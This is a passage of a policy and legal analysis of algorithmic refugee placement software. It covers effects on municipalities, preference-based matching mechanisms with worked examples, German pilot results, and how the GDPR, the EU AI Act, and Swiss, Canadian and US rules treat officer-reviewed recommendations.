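Towns and regions can also lose by the recommendation. In the example with groups A and B, random placement would leave 27.5 people in work in location 1 and 20 in location 2. The arrangement that puts the most people in work overall sends all of group A to location 1, where 45 find work, and all of group B to location 2, where only five do. Both places receive 50 refugees, as their quotas require, but location 2 has 45 people who need support instead of 30.

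A real case is unlikely to be this extreme, but the division of costs matters in the Netherlands. A 2021 law makes municipalities responsible for getting newcomers into work, and COA promotes GeoMatch to them as a way to save on welfare. The savings may go mainly to the municipalities that receive the most employable people. Quotas also don't measure every kind of capacity. Fifty single adults and ten families with 30 children may count the same toward a quota, but only the families need 30 places in local schools.

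Under any quota system, some refugees have to live in the less promising regions. NL Times' *Refugees' chance of work increased by better housing division* reports a CPB estimate that refugees placed in a favorable region were almost one and a half times as likely to have a job ten years later as those placed in an unfavorable one. Yet CPB slides from 2018, which share the title of the CPB background document, conclude that changing the regional quotas would hardly raise refugees' chances of a job. This suggests that the Dutch government would gain little by exempting weaker regions, and that the choice of which refugees to send there matters more.

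The Swiss researchers consulted the cantons when designing their trial. The Dutch project plan listed the Immigration Policy Lab, the national statistics office and Deloitte as partners, but no municipalities or refugee organizations.

An agency could protect places the same way as groups, by setting a minimum average employment score for each town. This might reduce the predicted employment gain more than the group minimums did, since the gain fell by almost a third when Annie MOORE's developers tried a minimum family size at each office.

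## What say does the refugee have?

Refugees usually have very little say, because officers decide and the software advises only the officers. Swiss officers can consider a refugee's wishes only within the narrow legal exceptions. COA's interviewers ask about wishes, but another employee may make the final choice. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Why Matching Matters*, most government resettlement programs place people by capacity and short-term criteria, not by their skills or preferences. When Acharya and colleagues designed a method that uses refugees' wishes, they knew of no systematic data on those wishes in the United States or elsewhere.

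### Why governments rarely ask

Fixed quotas are the main obstacle to giving refugees a say in where they live. Many refugees want to live in the same few places, so the government has to disappoint most of them even if it asks for their preferences. Asking also takes staff time and interpreters, and officials may doubt that new arrivals can compare places they have never seen.

There is some basis for that doubt. In 2023 a pilot called Re:Match moved displaced Ukrainians from Poland to German towns after asking what they wanted. Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024) report in *Re:Match* that 46 percent of participants put a large city first. Interviews showed that many thought small German towns lacked the services they needed, and didn't know how easily they could reach a city by train. Some also wanted a private apartment quickly, which is harder to find in a large city.

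That is a better argument for informing refugees than for leaving them out. Re:Match staff began explaining these things during the interviews, and the towns said people arrived better prepared. But the explanations can steer refugees' answers, and a project with apartments to fill in small towns has a reason to describe small towns favorably.

The simplest argument for asking refugees where they want to live is that they have to live with the result, in Switzerland often for years. Choosing a place may also change how they feel about it. An official in Rottenburg am Neckar, the smallest town in the pilot, told the evaluators that refugees arriving by bus sometimes almost want to turn around because they don't know the town. The Re:Match participants, the official said, knew what to expect and had decided to come. This is one official's impression, but a better employment forecast can't provide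 that benefit.

Refugees also know things that the records leave out. In Switzerland, for example, an Arabic speaker who also speaks French could rank the French-speaking cantons of Geneva and Vaud first. Switzerland has only 26 cantons, but the United Kingdom has hundreds of possible destinations, and *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (2022), a paper on combining refugees' wishes with predictions, considers it unrealistic to expect a family to rank them.

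People who dislike a place may also leave it. The Migration Policy Institute blames narrow placement criteria for high rates of onward movement. Research cited by Acharya and colleagues found that refugees who move within the United States mostly do so to find work or join people from their own country. If a family leaves after two months, its predicted score in the first town is of little use. This argument is weaker in Switzerland, which limits where refugees can move, but those limits make it more important to ask people before placing them.

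### Wishes above a minimum level of employment

Acharya and colleagues propose letting families choose in turn, as long as average predicted employment stays above a minimum set by the government. They call this a constrained priority mechanism. The computer puts the families in random order and gives each one its favorite place if that place has an opening and the families still waiting can be distributed in a way that meets the minimum.

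The check for sending family i to place l is

(P + v(i,l) + R) ÷ n ≥ m

P is the total score of the families already placed, and v(i,l) is this family's predicted employment score in the place it wants. R is the highest total the remaining families could reach in the remaining openings, n is the number of families, and m is the minimum average.

Suppose three families are choosing among three towns with one opening each.

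| | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| Family 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | C, B, A |
| Family 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | B, C, A |

The government sets the minimum at 0.40, so the three scores must add up to at least 1.20.

1. Family 1 asks for A. The best arrangement for the others is then family 2 in B and family 3 in C, for a total of 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.30. Family 1 gets A.
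2. Family 2 asks for C. That would leave B for family 3, and the total would be only 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80. The program refuses and tries family 2's second choice, B, which keeps the total at 1.30. Family 2 gets B.
3. Family 3 wants B, but family 2 has taken it. It gets its second choice, C.

A higher minimum leaves less room for wishes:

| Minimum average | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Resulting average |
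|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (first choice) | C (first choice) | B (first choice) | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | A (first choice) | B (second choice) | C (second choice) | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | B (second choice) | A (third choice) | C (second choice) | 0.53 |

Families have no reason to lie about their preferences. By the time family 2 chooses, the scores and family 1's placement have determined which towns it can have, so pretending to dislike B wouldn't get it into C.

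Families can also rank only the places they know. If none of a family's ranked places passes the check, the program puts the family on hold until everyone else has had a turn, then places all the families on hold so that total predicted employment is as high as possible. Ranking only some places is convenient for people who know little about the country, but it weakens the guarantee about honesty. Acharya and colleagues assume that a family doesn't care which of its unranked places it gets. A family that does care, but left those places out because it knew too little about them, might have done better with a different list.

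The method can also miss a sensible compromise. In an example from the paper, one family gets its first choice, where its score is 0.1, and the other gets its last choice, where its score is 0.9. Giving both families their second choices, with scores of 0.5 each, would produce the same average. Families choosing in turn would never reach this compromise, because whoever goes first takes their favorite.

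The order in which families are placed therefore matters a lot. Acharya and colleagues suggest starting with families whose scores hardly differ between places, since giving them the place they prefer reduces employment only slightly. In their simulations, this gave more families one of their top three places. But they warn that such an order could systematically put people from certain backgrounds last.

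### How much employment do wishes cost?

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on 561 families whom an American agency had placed in the third quarter of 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers estimated their preferences from earlier refugees' moves. They predicted how likely each family was to leave each location, and ranked first the one the family was least likely to leave. They kept each family's top ten and treated the other locations as equally unattractive.

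| Arrangement | Employment after 90 days | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| Actual placements | 34% (observed) | Not given |
| Wishes first | 41% (predicted) | About 25% |
| Highest possible employment | 52% (predicted) | 15% |

Even when families' wishes came first, three-quarters of the families did not get any of their top three locations. Their inferred preferences were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, so the popular places filled up. Far more families missed out because places were limited than because the assignment also aimed to raise employment. The first increases in the required minimum level of employment denied the fewest families their wishes, so a government could gain some employment without giving up most of the benefit of asking families where they want to live.

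The 41 percent partly reflects the program's choices, because many families couldn't get a place in their top ten and the program was free to send them where their scores were highest. When the researchers used complete rankings and followed wishes alone, predicted employment was 36 percent, barely above the actual rate. Families' preferences were almost unrelated to where they were predicted to find work, with an average correlation of only 0.03 between a family's preferences and its scores.

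Refugees may not know where they could find work, or may care more about other things. Acharya and colleagues suggest showing families their predicted prospects before they rank the places. If their rankings then matched the predictions more closely, the government would have to refuse fewer of their choices.

These figures have the usual weakness of a backtest, and the families' preferences are also a guess. Someone may stay in a town they dislike because they can't afford to leave. When the researchers tried to correct for the cost of moving, the estimated preferences became even more alike, and at every minimum fewer families got one of their top three places.

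In the 2022 paper on trade-offs, a government instead sets the limit as a share of the highest possible integration score, such as 90 percent. The program then looks for the matching above that limit that best satisfies all the families' wishes together. Since no family chooses first, the program can at least consider compromises like the one with two second choices.

### When towns have priorities too

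Two-sided matching combines refugees' preferences among towns with each town's order of priority among refugees. A town with a specialist hospital might put families with serious medical needs first. The method is best known from school choice, where pupils rank schools and schools have rules about whom to admit first.

Economists look for a stable matching, in which no family prefers another town that either has room for it or has given the places it needs to families with lower priority. A family can then see that it didn't get the town it wanted because those places went to families with higher priority.

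If each family takes one place, a procedure called deferred acceptance always finds a stable matching. Every family applies to its favorite town. Each town provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected families apply to their next choice, where they may replace a family with lower priority. The placements become final when there are no more rejections.

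This can fail once families need several places. Suppose town X has two places and town Y has one. A couple needs both places in X, while Dawit and Salma each need one place. Dawit prefers Y and Salma prefers X, but each would accept either town. In X, Dawit has first priority, followed by the couple and then Salma. In Y, Salma has priority over Dawit.

- Start with the couple in X and Salma in Y. Dawit has priority over the couple in X, so he takes one of their places, and they have to leave.
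- X now has a free place. Salma prefers X, so she moves there from Y.
- Y is now empty. Dawit prefers it and moves there.
- Only Salma is left in X. The couple has priority over her, so they take both places.
- Salma goes back to Y, where she has priority over Dawit. Everyone is back where they started.

Every other arrangement of these four people also leaves someone with a claim to a better place, so no stable matching exists.

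In 2023, Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym published a version of deferred acceptance for refugee families of different sizes. Ehlers and Yenmez (2026) show in *Priority Blockers* that protecting priorities in such a system can leave places empty. Their example, based on HIAS data from fiscal 2017, is a Los Angeles office with room for three adults and three children. After the office accepts a couple, the next family in line, with two adults and three children, doesn't fit, but the parent with one child behind them would. If the office has to respect the larger family's priority, it turns away the smaller one too.

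In simulations with 20 HIAS localities, 41 to 48 percent of families placed by the 2023 method could have moved somewhere they preferred without displacing anyone. Ehlers and Yenmez propose skipping a family that doesn't fit and taking the next one that does. This improved the placements of 19 to 33 percent of families and made none worse off. But 21 to 83 percent of families strongly envied another family's placement, depending on the simulated preferences, and some could gain by misreporting their preferences.

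Putting smaller families first removes the incentive to lie in the simplest case, where towns have only one kind of limit, such as the number of beds. It also shifts placements toward small families and lowers predicted employment. Large refugee families already have trouble finding housing, so an agency should be reluctant to adopt that rule just to prevent lying.

Like the employment simulation, this one used invented or inferred preferences because HIAS had no record of the real ones. Two-sided matching has been easier to use where both sides volunteer. HIAS's RUTH tool, for example, took account of what Ukrainian refugees wanted and what their American hosts could offer. For ordinary placements, an agency would first have to set each town's priority order.

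### What happened when German projects asked?

Germany first distributes asylum seekers among its federal states by quota. The federal migration office's (BAMF) *Initial Distribution of asylum seekers (EASY)* (2022) describes this step as anonymous, with no names or personal identification numbers in the system. The states then send people to municipalities, usually also by quota and with little attention to individual needs.

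Match'In works at this second stage. The universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg developed it with four states between 2021 and 2025. According to the project's own summary, Match'In (2026), the program collects information about each person's health, vulnerabilities, education, languages, work experience and family. It also asks about preferences, including hobbies and whether the person would like to live close to nature. Municipalities describe their housing, jobs and support services. The program then ranks the municipalities for each person and proposes the ranking to the state authority, whose officials still decide.

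The first phase tested the tool in over 20 municipalities with adults traveling alone, according to Match'In's *Pilot project for the distribution of asylum seekers*. The project's summaries don't give the number of people placed.

FAU's *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (2025), a summary from the university in Erlangen-Nuremberg, reports that the tool can consider about 60 criteria and fits people to places better than mostly random allocation. The better fit is unsurprising, because a program that ranks towns by 60 criteria should beat a random draw on those same criteria. A comparison of health, happiness and employment between people placed this way and those the states placed as usual would be more informative, but the summary reports none. It also reports wide acceptance among the people involved, and says that collecting the data took a lot of time.

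A second phase, due to run until 2027, extends the tool to families and adds an app in which asylum seekers can enter their own information. The app should save social workers time and might also produce more candid answers, although people who struggle with the form may still need help.

Re:Match gave participants more influence. They answered several dozen questions and rated the importance of 16 city services and characteristics. The program ruled out cities without suitable accommodation or medical support, scored the others by each household's priorities, and looked for the best overall result for the group. Each household then had up to a week to accept or refuse its match.

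The first phase moved 78 people in 34 households to six municipalities between April and September 2023. The second phase, in 2024, brought the total to 137 people in eight municipalities, according to *Re:MatchJob*, a page by Berlin Governance Platform, the think tank that ran the project. The table shows some first-phase results from Smith and colleagues, who worked for the organizations involved. A wish counts as a top priority if the participant gave it one of their three highest scores.

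| Wish | Participants who made it a top priority | Of those, matched to a city that met it |
|---|---|---|
| German courses | 100% | 100% |
| Quick access to private housing | 98% | 50% |
| Preferred city size | 89% | 65% |
| Job training | 89% | 78% |
| Work in their own field | 85% | 91% |
| Living near friends or family | 29% | 25% |

Participants could give several wishes the same score, and on average they had about eight top priorities out of 16. Many of these are easy to satisfy if every city offers the service. A wish for a German course counted as matched if the city taught the right level, even if the course was full. The program did much worse on housing and on living near friends or family, where the choice of city probably mattered most to people.

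About 42 percent of those offered a match withdrew. Most of these households gave an unrelated emergency as the reason, and Smith and colleagues found no link between withdrawing and the quality of the match. Participants already had a safe place to stay in Poland, so they lost little by refusing. A refugee in a camp might accept a poor match because there is no other offer. The right to refuse is therefore much more useful to someone with a tolerable alternative.

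Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) reports on a survey that 32 adults answered a year after they moved. Ninety-one percent still lived in the city they had been matched with, and the rest had moved less than about 80 kilometers away because they couldn't find affordable housing. Rules on social benefits can restrict such moves, so staying doesn't always mean that a person is satisfied. Still, 63 percent said the city seemed a good match, and 88 percent thought joining the program had been a good decision.

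Only four people in the follow-up, about 12 percent, had any work. More than half were in full-time language classes, and many were mothers. The report compares the 12 percent with 18 percent employment in a large survey of Ukrainians in Germany, but four people are far too few to show whether matching helped or hurt. The follow-up also had no control group and excluded everyone who had refused a match. The Migration Policy Institute calls tools like Re:Match promising but says they lack rigorous evaluation data. The pilot shows that a small project can ask refugees what they want and act on the answers, but it is still unknown whether this leads to better lives than ordinary placement.

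### Advice to the person who moves

The Canadian version of GeoMatch was meant to advise economic immigrants, who choose where to live. Nobody would need to override the software, because an immigrant who disagreed with its recommendation could go somewhere else.

This changes what counts as a good recommendation, because a tool that advises individuals has to rank places by what each person stands to gain. In the earlier example with places X and Y, the optimizer sends family 1 to its second-best place so that family 2 can have X. An official can defend that as the best use of two openings, but as advice to family 1 it would be misleading unless the program explained that it was asking the family to give something up for strangers.

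Without quotas, both families can go to X if they like. This is fine as long as X has enough jobs and housing, but if thousands of people get the same advice, they may compete for them, and the forecast will become too optimistic. The program could spread its suggestions over several good places, though it couldn't make anyone follow them.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the Canadian tool. Bansak and colleagues count Canada among the countries with pilots, but LMU Munich's *Refugee Integration through Algorithmic Location Matching* mentions a 2022 test in Norway and doesn't list Canada. No published result shows how many immigrants received advice, how many followed it, or whether they earned more.

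Measuring the effect of advice would probably take a large trial. If good advice raised a person's chance of work by ten percentage points, but only one in ten people changed destination because of it, the average gain among everyone advised would be one point. That is about half the gain that the Swiss trial only just detected with 2,000 cases.

Refugees placed under quotas can't have the same freedom, but they could have some. For example, when all three regions that GeoMatch suggests to COA have openings, COA could explain the differences and let the refugee choose.

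## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

Several legal systems give people stronger protections when a computer makes an important decision about them. An agency that uses placement software can argue that these protections don't apply because its officers decide and the software only advises. The European Union's highest court has made that argument harder to rely on, though no court or regulator there is known to have ruled on a refugee placement tool. Switzerland, Canada and the United States each distinguish recommendations from decisions differently.

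### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule seems at first not to apply to placement, because an officer has the final say.

The Court of Justice of the EU made that reading much harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how similar people behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only passed on information and that its clients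 made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

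The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how clients used the scores. A 97 percent acceptance rate is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of strong reliance.

### Would a placement recommendation count?

The GDPR doesn't cover placements by the Swiss government. But suppose an agency in an EU country used the Swiss tool in the same way, and its officers accepted 97 percent of the recommendations. The program produces each recommendation from personal data without human help, so after the SCHUFA ruling, any dispute over whether the recommendation counts as a decision would mostly be about how much the officers rely on it.

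The Swiss trial provides unusually direct evidence of how recommendations affect officers' decisions. Bansak and colleagues report that showing officers GeoMatch's choice of canton raised the share of cases sent there by about 88 percentage points. In the credit case, banks might have refused some of the same people without the score, but the Swiss trial's randomization rules out a similar explanation for the increase. A recommended canton is also closer to a finished decision than a credit score is, because the officer only has to accept it, while a bank still has to choose a cutoff.

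The agency's best reply is that its officers check each file before the recommendation appears. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An officer who checks every file for relatives and medical treatment, and can choose another place, might meet this standard even while accepting nearly every recommendation. The agency would need records of those checks, but Swiss officers had to write an explanation only when they rejected a recommendation.

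The agency could also argue, less convincingly, that the choice of place isn't significant enough, because a refugee has to live somewhere and going to the GeoMatch canton added less than a month of work over three years on average. But the placement determines where a family lives and which job market it faces, and Article 22 concerns the effect of the decision, not how much better it is than an alternative.

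Another argument is about who holds the information. SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, and the Court worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved. In the Dutch pilot, according to Alajak and colleagues, COA is the data controller, responsible for how the data are used, and the Immigration Policy Lab is a processor acting for it. COA can't send a refugee to another organization for an explanation, so a judge might see no such gap. But the Court also interpreted "decision" broadly, and that reasoning doesn't depend on the number of organizations.

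A tool has a good chance of falling under Article 22 if it shows a single place without reasons and officers almost always accept that choice. There is a stronger case that the Dutch version falls outside the article, because a person has to choose among at least three regions and the interviewer can add others. That case is weaker when the interviewer adds nothing, since the software has then ruled out 32 of the 35 regions.

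In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had blocked some drivers' accounts through automated decisions, even though its staff had a formal role. The court found that the staff had contributed little more than a symbolic act.

### What would an agency have to do under Article 22?

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so refugees don't have to object before it applies. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The contract exception doesn't apply because a placement isn't a contract. Consent is doubtful because it must be freely given, and a refugee who depends on the agency for housing can hardly refuse.

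The remaining option is legislation that authorises the automated decision. The Dutch law that implements the GDPR has a general exception for automated decisions in public tasks, but the exception does not cover decisions based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation, and a forecast of who will find work almost certainly counts. If Article 22 applied to GeoMatch, the Dutch government would probably need a more specific law.

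That law would have to let refugees obtain human review, express their views and challenge the result. It could allow decisions based on health or ethnic origin only if the person explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justified them. Recital 71, in the GDPR's introductory text, adds that solely automated decisions shouldn't concern children. This is a problem for a tool that places whole families, although a recital isn't binding by itself.

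Refugees could also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the Court said this means the procedure and principles actually used, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, COA could tell a 41-year-old electrician that a different region would have been on his list if he were 30. The general description on its website doesn't give him that kind of information.

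An agency can avoid most of these duties by ensuring that the officer actually makes the decision. It could show officers the main reasons for each recommendation and keep a short record of what they checked before accepting it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments seem to have dropped this change from an early draft of their own position, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their final negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The summaries of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Gen Temizer Erdogan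 Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) don't mention Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also adopts a position, so the existing rule still applies.

### Is placement software high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems mainly by their intended use. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and many of them involve software that only helps an official decide. Four of the listed uses are similar to refugee placement.

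| Use listed in Annex III | Does placement fit? |
|---|---|
| Helping authorities examine whether someone qualifies for asylum, a visa or a residence permit | Probably not, because placement is a separate decision |
| Assessing a security, health or irregular migration risk that a person poses | No, because poor job prospects aren't such a risk |
| Evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or granting or withdrawing them | Possibly, if placement is part of granting housing |
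| Recruiting or selecting workers | No, because the tool doesn't choose anyone for a job |

The asylum entries appear under a broad heading about migration, but the heading alone doesn't make a system high-risk. Timing could cause confusion in the Netherlands, where the title of a COA work instruction from April 2024 suggests that screening for the pilot can start before a person has a permit. Even then, GeoMatch estimates where someone might find work and has no role in deciding whether they get protection.

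The entry on public services is the more plausible one. The Act's recitals include housing assistance among essential services, and refugees in the Netherlands get their housing through COA's placement. But the entry is mainly about whether someone receives a benefit, while the software helps decide where a refugee will live, so the more natural reading is that the entry doesn't cover it. That reading would be less convincing if refusing the assigned region meant losing help with housing, because the placement would then affect whether the person got the service at all.

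No authority is known to have decided this. The Commission has to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk systems, and an example about refugee placement would remove much of the doubt.

If placement does fall within Annex III, the exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk and the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. An agency could say that three suggested regions are preparation for the officer's choice, but that would not exempt a system that profiles refugees. The first version of GeoMatch at Global Refuge would have had a better claim to the exemption, because it didn't predict anyone's employment.

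### What would the high-risk rules change?

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Officers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and disregard a recommendation. The Swiss screen would probably fail this requirement, because it shows only the name of a canton, which gives an officer little to interpret. HIAS's screen comes closer, because it shows how moving a family changes the forecast.

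The agency would do most of the daily work. Article 26 requires it to assign trained overseers with real authority, monitor the system, and notify the people affected, even if the system only assists with decisions. The agency must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a placement tool. Employment results take a year in the Netherlands and took three in Switzerland, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months couldn't compare the software's recommendations with what happened.

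Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. COA has already done some of this work. Berenschot's 2024 assessment covered data protection and the impact of the AI. Deloitte's audit was less complete because it did not review key safeguards. According to Alajak and colleagues, this omission leaves it uncertain whether the project fully complies with the GDPR and whether personal data could leak outside the EU.

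Article 86 would help refugees most directly. Someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that officials take "on the basis of" a system's output, so nobody has to prove that the official approved the recommendation without reviewing it. But the agency only has to explain the decision. It doesn't have to move anyone.

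These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments on June 29, 2026. *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), an article in the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as December 2, 2027. Older systems may have longer, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance.

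### Switzerland: almost no ground for appeal

Neither EU law binds the SEM. Switzerland's revised data protection act took effect on September 1, 2023, two months after the last placements in the trial. Article 21 requires an authority to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated means, if the decision has legal consequences for them or seriously affects them. They can then ask to give their views and to have a person review the decision, unless the authority was entitled to decide without hearing them first.

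The word "exclusively" probably puts GeoMatch outside the rule, because an officer accepts or changes every recommendation. A Swiss court could follow the SCHUFA reasoning, but it doesn't have to. Another part of the act, which may matter more, generally requires federal authorities to have a basis in a statute passed by parliament before they profile people, whoever makes the final decision. If the SEM used GeoMatch routinely, it would have to show that existing asylum law provides that basis.

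Under Article 27 of the Asylum Act, the SEM must consider the legitimate interests of both the cantons and the asylum seekers when it assigns people. But asylum seekers can appeal an assignment only on the ground that it violates family unity. Under that wording, a man could not appeal even if he could prove that the model had confused his native language with another and that he was sent to the wrong canton as a result. The article doesn't list an overlooked health need as a ground either.

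The Swiss rule predates the software, and refugees had the same narrow right when cantons were assigned almost at random. The software gives them more to dispute than random assignment did, because it relies on a forecast of their job prospects, which can contain errors that a refugee would be the first to notice.

### Canada covers systems that assist

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Software that recommends a decision would therefore be covered even if an officer always reviewed the recommendation, whether or not the officer had a real role in the decision.

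Before using such a system, a department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the results. The department must tell people that it uses automation, explain its decisions and say how to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision.

The directive applies to administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights or interests. It would cover software that helped the immigration department choose a city for refugees it resettles. The Canadian version of GeoMatch is probably not covered, because no official decides where economic immigrants will live.

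### Do American rules bind private agencies?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects things such as someone's rights or their access to housing, employment or government services. AI can qualify as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies have to test high-impact systems, assess their effects, train the staff who use them and offer a way to appeal where appropriate.

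A tool like Annie MOORE could meet that definition, but HIAS and Global Refuge are private nonprofits, and the memorandum is addressed to federal agencies. The memorandum also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf, but it is unclear whether that includes a nonprofit with federal funding. A contractor that supplies a service to the government is probably covered, but an organization that receives federal money to run a program for the public has a good argument that it isn't covered. Resettlement agencies have traditionally worked under agreements to run such programs. The Office of Refugee Resettlement could remove the doubt by writing the same requirements into its agreements.

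The Refugee Act of 1980, an older law, may matter more. It requires the government to consider job opportunities, affordable housing and refugees' chances of becoming self-sufficient when it sets placement policy, which supports the purpose of both tools. But it also requires the assistance and services it funds to be provided "without regard to race, religion, nationality, sex, or political opinion", and Annie MOORE uses nationality and gender to predict employment. Sending an Arabic speaker to an office with an interpreter is easy to defend, because the reason is language. Sending a woman to a different city from a man with the same record, because the model scores women differently there, is harder to defend. No court is known to have decided whether choosing a city counts as providing assistance.

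The rules compare as follows. The last column assumes that the rule covers the tool.

| Rule | What brings a tool under it | Does an officer's final say take it outside? | What a refugee could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated decision, or an output that others draw strongly on | Only if the officer's role is real | Human review, an explanation and a challenge |
| EU AI Act | A use listed in Annex III | Not if it profiles people | Notice and an explanation |
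| Swiss data protection act, Article 21 | An exclusively automated decision | Probably | Notice and sometimes human review |
| Canadian directive | Assisting or replacing an official's judgment | No | Notice, an explanation and information on how to challenge |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Being a principal basis for a significant decision | No | An appeal, where appropriate |

### What do the agencies promise?

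In the published accounts of HIAS, Global Refuge, COA and the Swiss trial, staff make the final decision. But these accounts describe only what an officer may do. They don't set a minimum check that an officer must make before accepting a recommendation, or give refugees a right to ask for one. An article on an agency's website, such as HIAS's, is also weaker than a rule, because the agency can change its practice without telling anyone. A useful policy would list what the officer must look for in each file, specify who reviews complaints and set a deadline for answering them.

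UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, refers refugees to governments for resettlement but doesn't choose their towns. The *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022) state that its staff must be able to override an AI system. They also state that UN bodies should not, as a rule, leave decisions affecting fundamental rights to AI. The principles don't bind the SEM, COA or the American nonprofits, though a government could adopt the same standard for the refugees it accepts.

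### Who answers for a bad placement?

A placement can go wrong because an officer misses a note in the file, an agency keeps poor records of its offices, or a developer builds a model that overrates one region. In practice, refugees will nearly always have to complain to the agency, because it makes the placement and employs the officer.

Under Switzerland's Government Liability Act, the federal government pays for damage that its officials unlawfully cause, whether or not they were at fault, and the injured person can't sue the official. But a court hearing such a claim can't reconsider whether a final decision was lawful, so a refugee who had no ground to appeal against the choice of canton can't use a claim for damages to challenge it.

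In the EU, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful use of their data. In the Netherlands, a claim would mainly be against COA because it is the controller. The Immigration Policy Lab would be liable as a processor only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored COA's lawful instructions. If a developer instead ran its own scoring service and sold the results to several agencies, its role would be more like SCHUFA's, and a court could treat the developer as the one making the automated decision.

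The AI Act would give the developer duties, including testing and documentation, even if it is based in California. These duties fall on the organization the Act calls the provider, which might instead be COA if it put the system into service under its own name. This is a real possibility because the Dutch project has its own title, *Kansrijke Koppeling*, or "Promising Link". COA and the lab should agree in writing which of them is the provider.

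The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, also cover software. They are designed for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover a refugee whose only loss was a smaller chance of finding a job.

Proof is a bigger obstacle than any of these rules. Many refugees in the Swiss trial never worked in three years, regardless of how their canton was chosen, so long unemployment doesn't show that the placement was wrong. A refugee would have to show that they would probably have found work somewhere else, which even the trial couldn't establish for any one person. A missed medical need is much easier to prove, because the file can be checked for a note of it.

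Suppose the HIAS officer had accepted office E for Omar and Rima without reading the note about their child's wheelchair, and the family had ended up in a third-floor apartment. The software would have worked as designed, since it leaves such needs to staff. The officer would have made the mistake, but HIAS would have to fix it. The family would need an accessible apartment within days, and a claim for damages would take far longer.
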